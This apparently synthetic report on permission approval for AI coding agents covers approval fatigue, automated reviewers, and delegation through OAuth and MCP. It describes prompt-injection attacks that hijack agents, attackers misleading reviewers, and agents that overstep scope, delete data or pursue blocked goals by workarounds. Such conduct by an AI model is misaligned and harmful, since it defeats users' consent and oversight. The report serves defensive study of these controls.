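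An approval can last for one action, for a session or indefinitely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI offer both one-off and longer approvals. The narrowest approval in Codex overrides a refusal by its automated reviewer. It covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

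Refusing a request blocks the action but doesn't stop the agent from pursuing its goal. Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, and interrupts it after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

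Approval can fail even when the software works as designed. The approver may not be paying attention, or may have approved a whole class of actions months earlier. The request may not show what will run. Or someone may treat real consent as covering an action the user never considered.

### How closely people look

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in those it published in August 2026. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

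A high approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because most requests are harmless and a careful approver would also accept nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves 99.1% of requests. It is more informative to compare this with how users respond to plans, since they reject 39% of those Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, not because it seems dangerous, but they have evidently read it.

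Anthropic also measured attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. The testers blocked 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts imply the following breakdown:

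| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have caught only six more dangerous commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

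The testers worked in a staged environment where mistakes had no consequences, so they had less reason to read each command carefully than an engineer protecting a live database. The staging may also have favoured auto mode, which compares each command with the user's request, because the swapped-in commands were unrelated to the task. Harmful actions in real work usually arise from the task itself. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands either side blocked, and it was testing its own product to support a decision to make that product the default. The gap is still wide enough that auto mode probably does perform better than people clicking through routine prompts, but the 13.6% figure shouldn't be taken as the rate for experts reviewing a few important changes to their own systems.

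Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and the sample covered only accounts that had opted in to data use. Users also chose their own mode, so people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

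### Approvals that stay in a settings file

Users who tire of permission prompts can write a standing approval, a rule that approves a class of actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

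Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that appears to approve one tool approves almost anything the user's account can do. It is unclear whether Anthropic's percentages are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote rules has an extremely broad one; otherwise, about half do.

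*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safeguards turned off. Trębacz and colleagues attribute much of this to frequent approval prompts. People who can't get work done because of the interruptions write permissive rules or turn the sandbox off, and the rules still apply long after the task is over.

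Standing rules are hard to write well because they usually match the text of a command rather than its effect. Kiro, a code editor from AWS with a built-in agent, treats each command as a single string and checks only whether it starts with a trusted pattern. Kiro's *Privacy and security* warns that users are therefore fully responsible for choosing the patterns carefully. Rules that forbid actions have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a user's report that Claude Code read files in a forbidden credentials folder because the rule covered one tool and the agent used another.

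OpenAI recommends approving specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that any list of overly broad rules will be incomplete.

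### Requests that did not show what would run

Reading approval prompts carefully does not help users when the prompts omit the important fact. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes such a case in Kiro. The user approved reading a web page, which was reasonable. Hidden instructions in the page then led the agent to change one of its own settings files, and the change made Kiro run an attacker's code. Kiro either did not ask about the change or, in some cases, showed a warning and asked for approval but loaded the new settings regardless of the user's answer.

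The approval step itself failed because the agent could write to a file that determined what it would run without asking. Fishbein reported this on 11 February 2026, and on 3 April AWS wrote that the latest release contained a fix. Fishbein confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. AWS did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets customers track a vulnerability, but it did issue one for a related weakness in Kiro's file-writing tool that the security firm Cymulate had reported. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), version 0.11 fixed that problem. Kiro now asks for explicit approval before writing to any file on a protected list, even when the agent otherwise works unattended. Since version 1.0, it has also asked before any operation that the user has not explicitly allowed, though users can save their answers as standing approvals.

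*GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, reports a different mismatch in six coding assistants. The user saw the name of an ordinary file in the project, but the assistant changed a sensitive file outside it. Some of the assistants made the change without waiting for the user's answer.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | AWS released a fix on 27 May 2026 |
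| Cursor | The wrong file name | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | The wrong file name | Google released a fix on 22 May |
| Claude Code | The wrong file name | Anthropic rejected the report; later versions give a warning |
| Augment | No request | Augment acknowledged the report, with no fix by July |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Its maker acknowledged the report, with no fix by July |

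Claude Code had identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the approval prompt did not show it to the user. Anthropic replied that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand, because the user had chosen to trust the project folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz counters that a person can't give informed consent based on false information. Wiz has the better argument about the prompt because Claude Code generated the text that the user approved, even if trusting a folder may make the user responsible for its contents.

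In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about such files in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. This seems inconsistent with Wiz's findings, which list the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later warn the user. It generally advises working out the real target before showing the prompt, and never writing anything until the user has answered.

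An approval prompt can also describe a command accurately but omit its side effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested and auto mode allowed it. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes CAPER, which runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of what changed. In both tasks, CAPER blocked the command and explained why, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of the run, and reviews took about three seconds with or without the reports. A trial run is less useful for actions such as sending an email or changing a remote service, where the sandbox has to imitate the outside world.

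### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode replaces most of the user's prompts with decisions by a second language model, the reviewer. Reading and searching files skip the reviewer, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits elsewhere and the hand-off of work to a sub-agent all go to the reviewer. Exempting project files saves time, but it relies on edits having no effect until someone looks at them, and Pillar Security found that some project files cause other programs to run commands.

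The review has two stages. First, the model answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The first stage limits computation, and the second removes most false alarms.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly agreed. It leaves out tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the full transcript, the reviewer caught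 fewer overeager actions. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The reviewer is instructed to judge what an action would really do, including any script it would run, and to treat anything the user has not asked for or agreed to as unauthorised. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to unknown services, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. The decision returns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

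Anthropic's March 2026 tests gave these results:

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | harmless action blocked | about 850 (8.5%) | about 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous action allowed | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | dangerous action allowed | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

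The second stage spares users about 810 false alarms but lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. The 17% is imprecise because that set is so small. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But the sample wasn't random, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Attentive people had therefore caught some of these actions at the prompt, which the testers in the August experiment rarely did.

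In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). That is consent to some kind of cleanup, and overwriting the code's history is one way to do it, but the user did not mention doing that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier and the reviewer took this as permission for the next one. Anthropic writes that it has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

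These errors are difficult to remove because a reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether the user authorized it. Two people could both ask an agent to "clean up" when only one of them wants anything deleted. A stricter reviewer would catch more unauthorized actions but would also block actions that users intended.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the tests by outsiders

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. It reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so it checks a smaller part of the agent's activity. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the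 user.

Unlike auto mode, Auto-review can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. In tests on artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses in the wider set to cases that were not very serious. They also warn that human and automated attackers had misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

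Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find what auto mode's reviewer would miss. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates. The paper does raise questions that the changes did not settle, including what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days, and whether a reviewer should step in when the agent writes a risky change or wait until the agent is about to run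 it.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' reviewers against planted instructions. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This result shows little about how much auto mode contributes. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no reviewer at all, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded in 137 of the 720 attempts, and Auto-review reduced that number by more than two-thirds. By this measure, the test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the products under test. OpenAI had released a newer version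 of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

An attacker who studies a particular product may succeed much more often. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, got past auto mode in 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to end it as dangerous.

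All of these tests involved attacks or plainly dangerous commands. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, instead tested ordinary requests that leave their limits unstated. In one, a user asks for the deletion of old files belonging to a range of tickets and doesn't mention whose. The correct answer in the benchmark allows only the user's own. The agents sometimes went further, and their reviewers mostly let them:

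| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. But the test was hard, because its requests were deliberately ambiguous. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool result contained the rule that the agent broke, so nobody could have worked it out from them. A reviewer could still have treated the ambiguity as a reason to ask, since Anthropic's own principle is that a vague request doesn't authorise targets the agent chose for itself.

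When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers approved 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not help in the same way. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one only because the model declined to answer every request that reached the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

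Even when the limits were stated, reviewers approved some out-of-scope actions. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code couldn't always tell whose job an agent was cancelling, because the command may contain only the job's number, and the owner's name appears in a tool result they don't see. Hiding tool results protects reviewers from planted instructions. But in a separate comparison across several models, reviewers that were given the rules approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see tool results, and 4% when they could.

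### What to leave to the user

The main argument for human approval is that the user knows what they meant. No reviewer can find a limit in a transcript if the user never wrote it down. A careful person can also check facts the software lacks, such as whether a colleague still needs a file. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually examines each action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic also lets teams require a person's approval before an agent publishes code to a shared repository or proposes a change to it.

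Few people examine each action they approve, and many could not judge it if they did. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Cowork a virtual machine partly because, they argue, office workers can't be expected to understand shell commands as developers can. Anthropic also found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's overall direction. This requires someone to be present and notice when the agent drifts, which gets harder with longer tasks and more agents.

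An automated reviewer applies the same scrutiny to the five-hundredth request as to the first. It also makes the same mistakes everywhere, so an attack that gets past it may work against every customer who uses that version. For this reason, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats its reviewer as a replacement for a sandbox. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments, and OpenAI advises customers to fix a badly configured sandbox before relying on the reviewer to approve exceptions. Since August, Claude Code's auto mode has also been designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

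The evidence favours automated review for routine commands, where the realistic alternative is a person clicking yes or a rule that approves everything. It favours people for decisions about scope, such as which files, whose jobs and which accounts a task may touch. Users seem to engage with these choices, given how often they reject plans. Stating the scope in the request also helps the agent stay within it. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the limits written in, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended with the system in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

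Those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong, and Yang and colleagues did not test that case. An agent could ask when the limits are unclear, but each question interrupts the user, and users who are interrupted often enough may start clicking through the questions too.

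## Delegation: how permissions pass to agents and sub-agents

An agent's action runs with a particular set of permissions, regardless of who approves it. Suppose Omar, who works in finance, builds an agent that answers questions about company spending and shares it with colleagues, including Dana. When Dana asks a question, the agent could use her permissions, Omar's or its own. The choice determines who can gain access through whom and whose name appears in the audit log.

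### Whose permissions the agent uses

If the agent uses Dana's permissions, she gains no access that she didn't already have. But other people can gain access by influencing what the agent reads, as when a supplier plants an instruction in an invoice, because the agent can do anything Dana can. The log shows Dana's name whether she or the agent acted. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, criticises the common practice of running agents on users' computers under the users' own accounts, because it makes it harder to establish who did what. Companies that deal with consumers have even less control. If customers give their passwords to an agent, the company may struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

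If the agent uses Omar's permissions, anyone he shares it with can use them too. Dana may have no right to see salaries, but if Omar does, the agent can fetch them for her, as in Siu and colleagues' salary example. The log attributes every query to Omar, including those he didn't know about. The same can happen across an organisation, because the operator provides the agent's credentials and, as Surapani and colleagues note, may connect tools that some users have no right to use. The quickest way to set this up is often with an API key, a fixed secret that a program presents to a service. NIST points out that the key doesn't prove identity, so the log may show only that the caller had it.

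An agent with its own identity can have a few permissions of its own, which an administrator can revoke without affecting anyone's account. This also suits an agent that works for no particular user, such as one that checks the accounts every night. But Dana can still gain access through the agent if it is allowed to read something she isn't. If the log names only the agent, nobody can trace a query back to her. *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy*, a guide by the software company DataRobot, adds that the tool will check only the agent's permissions, which are broader than they should be for the particular task.

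NIST therefore wants agents to have their own identifiers and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) turns this into technical rules. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each agent has exactly one identifier. Its access token names the agent in one field and the user it works for in another, and the service must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. A service that follows these rules can refuse to show Dana the salaries even if the agent may read them, and can record both names. This is close to the blend of user and agent identity that Anthropic's engineers expected.

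### The delegation rule, kept and broken

A delegate's permissions should lie within both the delegator's permissions and the needs of the task. Let D₀ be the permissions the user holds, Dₙ those that an agent holds after the *n*th hand-off, and Nₙ those that its task needs. The rule is then

Dₙ ⊆ Dₙ₋₁ ∩ Nₙ.

An agent may receive only permissions that its delegator holds and that its task needs. The delegation chain is the sequence of principals through which the authority passes. If every hand-off follows the rule, no agent in the chain can hold a permission that the user lacks.

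Suppose Dana can read invoices, pay them and send email, but can't read supplier contracts. She asks the main agent to check whether suppliers have overcharged the company and to email the result to her team. This task requires permission to read invoices, read contracts and send email. The main agent asks a sub-agent to compare the invoices with the contracts, which requires permission to read both.

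| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (D₀) | read invoices, pay invoices, send email | read invoices, pay invoices, send email |
| Main agent (D₁) | read invoices, send email | read invoices, pay invoices, send email |
| Sub-agent (D₂) | read invoices | read invoices, pay invoices, send email, read contracts |

In the broken version, the main agent receives all of Dana's permissions, although its task involves no payments. It passes them to a sub-agent that also has access to the contracts through Omar's account. Because both hand-offs include payment permissions that the tasks do not need, an instruction planted in an invoice could cause a payment to the supplier who wrote it. The report could also show Dana contracts she has no right to read, because the sub-agent has a permission that the main agent lacks.

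Under this rule, the sub-agent can't make the comparison without the contracts, so the agent must either tell Dana it can't finish or ask someone who has access to them. The main agent must also hold every permission its sub-agents will need, even those it never uses itself. Here, it may hold the right to read invoices only to pass it on. The agent at the top of a large team therefore tends to have the broadest permissions, and an attacker who takes control of it can do the most damage. A system could reduce this problem by recording the right to pass on a permission separately from the right to use it.

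Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge as well as form a simple chain. If Dana and Omar both send work to the same sub-agent, the rule has to hold for each request separately. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep both sets of permissions and use Omar's while working for Dana.

The rule also depends on somebody knowing which permissions the task needs. Kasselman and colleagues note that people usually describe an agent's task in ordinary language. They expect a planning step to translate that description into permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft does not cover how to do this. Existing standards are therefore more useful for keeping an agent within its delegator's permissions than for limiting it to what the task needs.

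### How a token records who acts for whom

Many web services handle delegation with OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The user approves the access, an authorization server issues an access token, and the application presents the token to the service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can exchange one token for another. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, has been an IETF standard since 2020. In Dana's case, the exchange could work as follows:

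1. The main agent sends the authorization server a token that identifies Dana as the person it is working for.
2. It adds a token that identifies the sub-agent as the party that will act, and specifies the service and the permissions required.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. Dana's token may itself specify who is allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token for the sub-agent.

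If the server records the delegation and grants only what the sub-agent needs, the new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Dana |
| Current actor ("act") | Sub-agent |
| Earlier actor (a second "act" inside the first) | Main agent |
| Recipient ("aud") | Invoice service |
| Permissions ("scope") | Read invoices |
| Expiry ("exp") | One minute after issue |

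The second token in step 2 is optional. Without it, the service can identify only Dana and can't detect that an agent is involved, which the standard calls impersonation. An organisation can therefore use token exchange correctly and still have a log that names only the user.

The nested entry records the delegation's history, but services must not use it to decide whether to allow a request. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". Under the standard, a service therefore can't refuse the sub-agent's request just because it distrusts the main agent listed earlier in the chain.

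The standard also allows, but does not require, each exchange to narrow the permissions. An agent can carelessly request more than it needs, because the requested permissions apply at every service named in the request. For example, an agent that needs to read invoices and write emails might request "read" and "write" at both services in a single token. It would then also be requesting permission to change invoices and read emails. Jones and colleagues advise limiting the number of services a request covers.

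Withdrawing a delegation is difficult too, because the new token isn't closely tied to the old one. If Dana cancels the main agent's token, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the system passes the cancellation on. The forwarders in capability systems avoid this problem.

Two further drafts are meant to make the records more consistent. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges, and propose six ways to do so. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent the acting party in different kinds of token.

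Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which apply to one operation and can include details such as the payment amount. An attacker who finds such a token in a log can't reuse it for a larger payment. The token protects these details from changes after the server issues it, but it doesn't help if the model had already chosen the wrong recipient.

The draft requires that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, since a planted instruction could cause it to reveal them. The draft also gives the authorization server the final decision on access to protected resources, so a user's click on "allow" inside a harness is not enough without a corresponding grant from the server.

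### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the connections between agents and tool servers. An authorization server issues tokens, and the tool server accepts them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to a bouncer. The tool server still has to check whether the token is valid for that server and whether local rules allow the call.

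The protocol's current revision dates from 28 July 2026. When an agent's software requests a token, it must name the server that will receive the token, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. The protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a token it has received to another service. Suppose Dana's agent calls an expenses server, which needs data from the company's bank. If the server forwarded the agent's token and the bank accepted it, the bank might log the request as coming directly from the agent. Any tool server that received a token could also try using it at other services. The expenses server should instead obtain a separate token for the bank. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using token exchange to do this.

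These rules control only where a token works. A token for a payment server still allows every payment that its permissions cover. The restriction to one server also depends on the authorization server supporting it.

Authorization remains optional in the protocol. Servers reached over the web should follow the protocol's authorization rules if they support authorization, but servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the agent's software should not follow them. A local server may therefore run with all the permissions of the user's account, whichever tool the agent calls.

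WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that naming the recipient has been required since June 2025 but that many people still don't do it. Compliance may be worse than WorkOS reports. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live tool servers on the internet. More than 40% exposed their tools without any authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated callers. Some of the open servers may not need authentication because they offer only public information, but that doesn't explain the flaws in the OAuth servers.

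### The work at the IETF and NIST

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as a proposal from engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on the identity of running programs later adopted it and, by September 2026, had replaced it with its own draft, which is still some way from being a standard. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, reports that the OAuth working group expanded its scope in June to include agents acting for users, and counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem.

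According to the same proposal, no standard defines a portable audit trail for delegation showing which agent used whose credential, for what, when and through which chain. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues partly addresses this by requiring each audit entry to record, among other things, the agent, any user or system it is acting for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that links related entries. The draft only recommends, however, that it be possible to reconstruct the whole chain, including the calls in between.

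NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper that asked how organisations should identify agents. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) leaves open, for instance, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions. The centre has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists the draft project description as future work. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

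### What a sub-agent inherits inside a harness

A token can show that the main agent acted for a particular user, but a sub-agent's model receives only the text that the harness gives it. In Claude Code, the main agent's instruction appears to the sub-agent as a message from the user. Anthropic explains that this makes tasks "look fully authorized" from inside the sub-agent.

Suppose Dana asks the main agent to find out why a test is failing. The main agent decides that old test data is causing the failure and tells a sub-agent to delete it. Dana never asked for a deletion, but the sub-agent's record contains what looks like a request from her. An automated reviewer that compared the sub-agent's actions only with that record would conclude that she had approved the deletion.

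Claude Code's auto mode therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer still has the user's messages and can identify the deletion as the main agent's idea. The reviewer can block the hand-off. If the hand-off goes ahead, the sub-agent's actions go through the same review as the main agent's.

When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer runs another check on everything it did, because planted instructions may have taken control of it during the task. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness adds a security warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent.

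This return check is considerably weaker than the hand-off check because it can't undo anything the sub-agent has done and relies on the main agent to heed the warning. The hand-off check can prevent harm, but it requires the same kind of judgement about consent that auto mode's reviewer often got wrong in Anthropic's March tests. Those tests don't give separate error rates for the two checks, so they don't show how much either one helps.

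Content can also gain trust when a sub-agent returns its results to the main agent. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted pages and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than the pages themselves, an instruction planted in a page gains credibility when the report includes it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that all six coding-agent harnesses it studied could treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction, and that automated review did not prevent the resulting attacks in the three harnesses that offer it.

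### What multi-agent frameworks leave out

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, assumes that an attacker may control everything an agent's model writes. Even then, a well-designed system should keep the agent within the permissions delegated to it, stop others from using its stolen credentials and leave a record of who was responsible. The paper derives eight requirements from this and compares them with three agent frameworks, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and a range of identity standards.

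The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. The table shows MCP's result for each requirement and the standards that, according to the paper, meet it in full.

| Requirement | MCP | Other standards that meet it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each hand-off can only narrow permissions | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
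| A credential works only for the program that received it | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE |
| Keys change automatically | Unclear | SPIFFE |
| Revocation takes effect promptly everywhere | Unclear | None |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Unclear | None |
| Software outside the model decides on access | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

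Biscuit is a token format that, like macaroons, lets holders add restrictions. SPIFFE gives running programs verifiable identities. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a cryptographic key that the token's holder must prove it has. The three entries are marked "unclear" because the paper rates MCP differently on these points in two places.

No single standard meets all eight requirements, but the paper puts more emphasis on the lack of a standard way to combine existing standards. Combined, they would make each hand-off produce a short-lived token that is narrower than the previous one, tied to the receiving agent, and checked by software outside the model. No standard meets the requirements for revocation or logging, which suggests that combining existing standards would still leave gaps.

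The evidence is strongest for LangGraph, which the researchers ran with a scripted agent and watched carry out calls outside its task. They only inspected the relevant code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and for MCP they only read the specification. The frameworks don't claim to be authorization systems, and a developer can add the missing controls. The finding describes what happens without those controls, as Mellafe Zuvic's audit did for individual tool calls.

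Finished products come with more controls because their makers have chosen the harness and its permissions. For example, Claude Cowork uses a session token with reduced rights. Claude Code's auto mode reviews hand-offs, but it would probably not satisfy the last requirement, because the reviewer is a language model that an attacker may be able to mislead.

The researchers built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools, to show that the requirements are achievable. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-off and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a broad token. The broker rejected 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

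The reduction from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks because the broker limits each sub-agent to its task, and the researchers generated tasks that needed only one or two actions on average. They have not tested the broker with a live model or released its code. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The speed does suggest that the main burden of such checks is setting up and running the system, not slower agents.

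The researchers also report that a stolen token still works if the attacker can present the identity of the agent it belongs to. The protection depends on telling agents apart reliably, which may be hard when a harness runs several of them in one process under one user account. Like the seL4 kernel in Alhindi's tests, the broker can't stop an agent from misusing a permission its task needs.

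## Documented cases in deployed systems

Access has grown through permitted channels in real products as well as in experiments, though few cases are publicly documented. Three incidents from 2026 affected real systems and people: the takeover of thousands of Instagram accounts, an unauthorised release of the coding assistant Cline, and an exposure of data inside Meta, the company that owns Instagram. In the other cases with enough published detail to analyse, researchers demonstrated that they could gain access and reported the problem to ServiceNow or Microsoft.

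### Instagram's account recovery tool

Meta uses AI to help people who are locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credited AI with making recovery faster and simpler, and an update on 19 March 2026 announced the release of an AI support assistant. On 17 April, outsiders began using an AI-assisted recovery system to take over Instagram accounts, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, according to a notice it filed in Maine, cited by Gizmodo.

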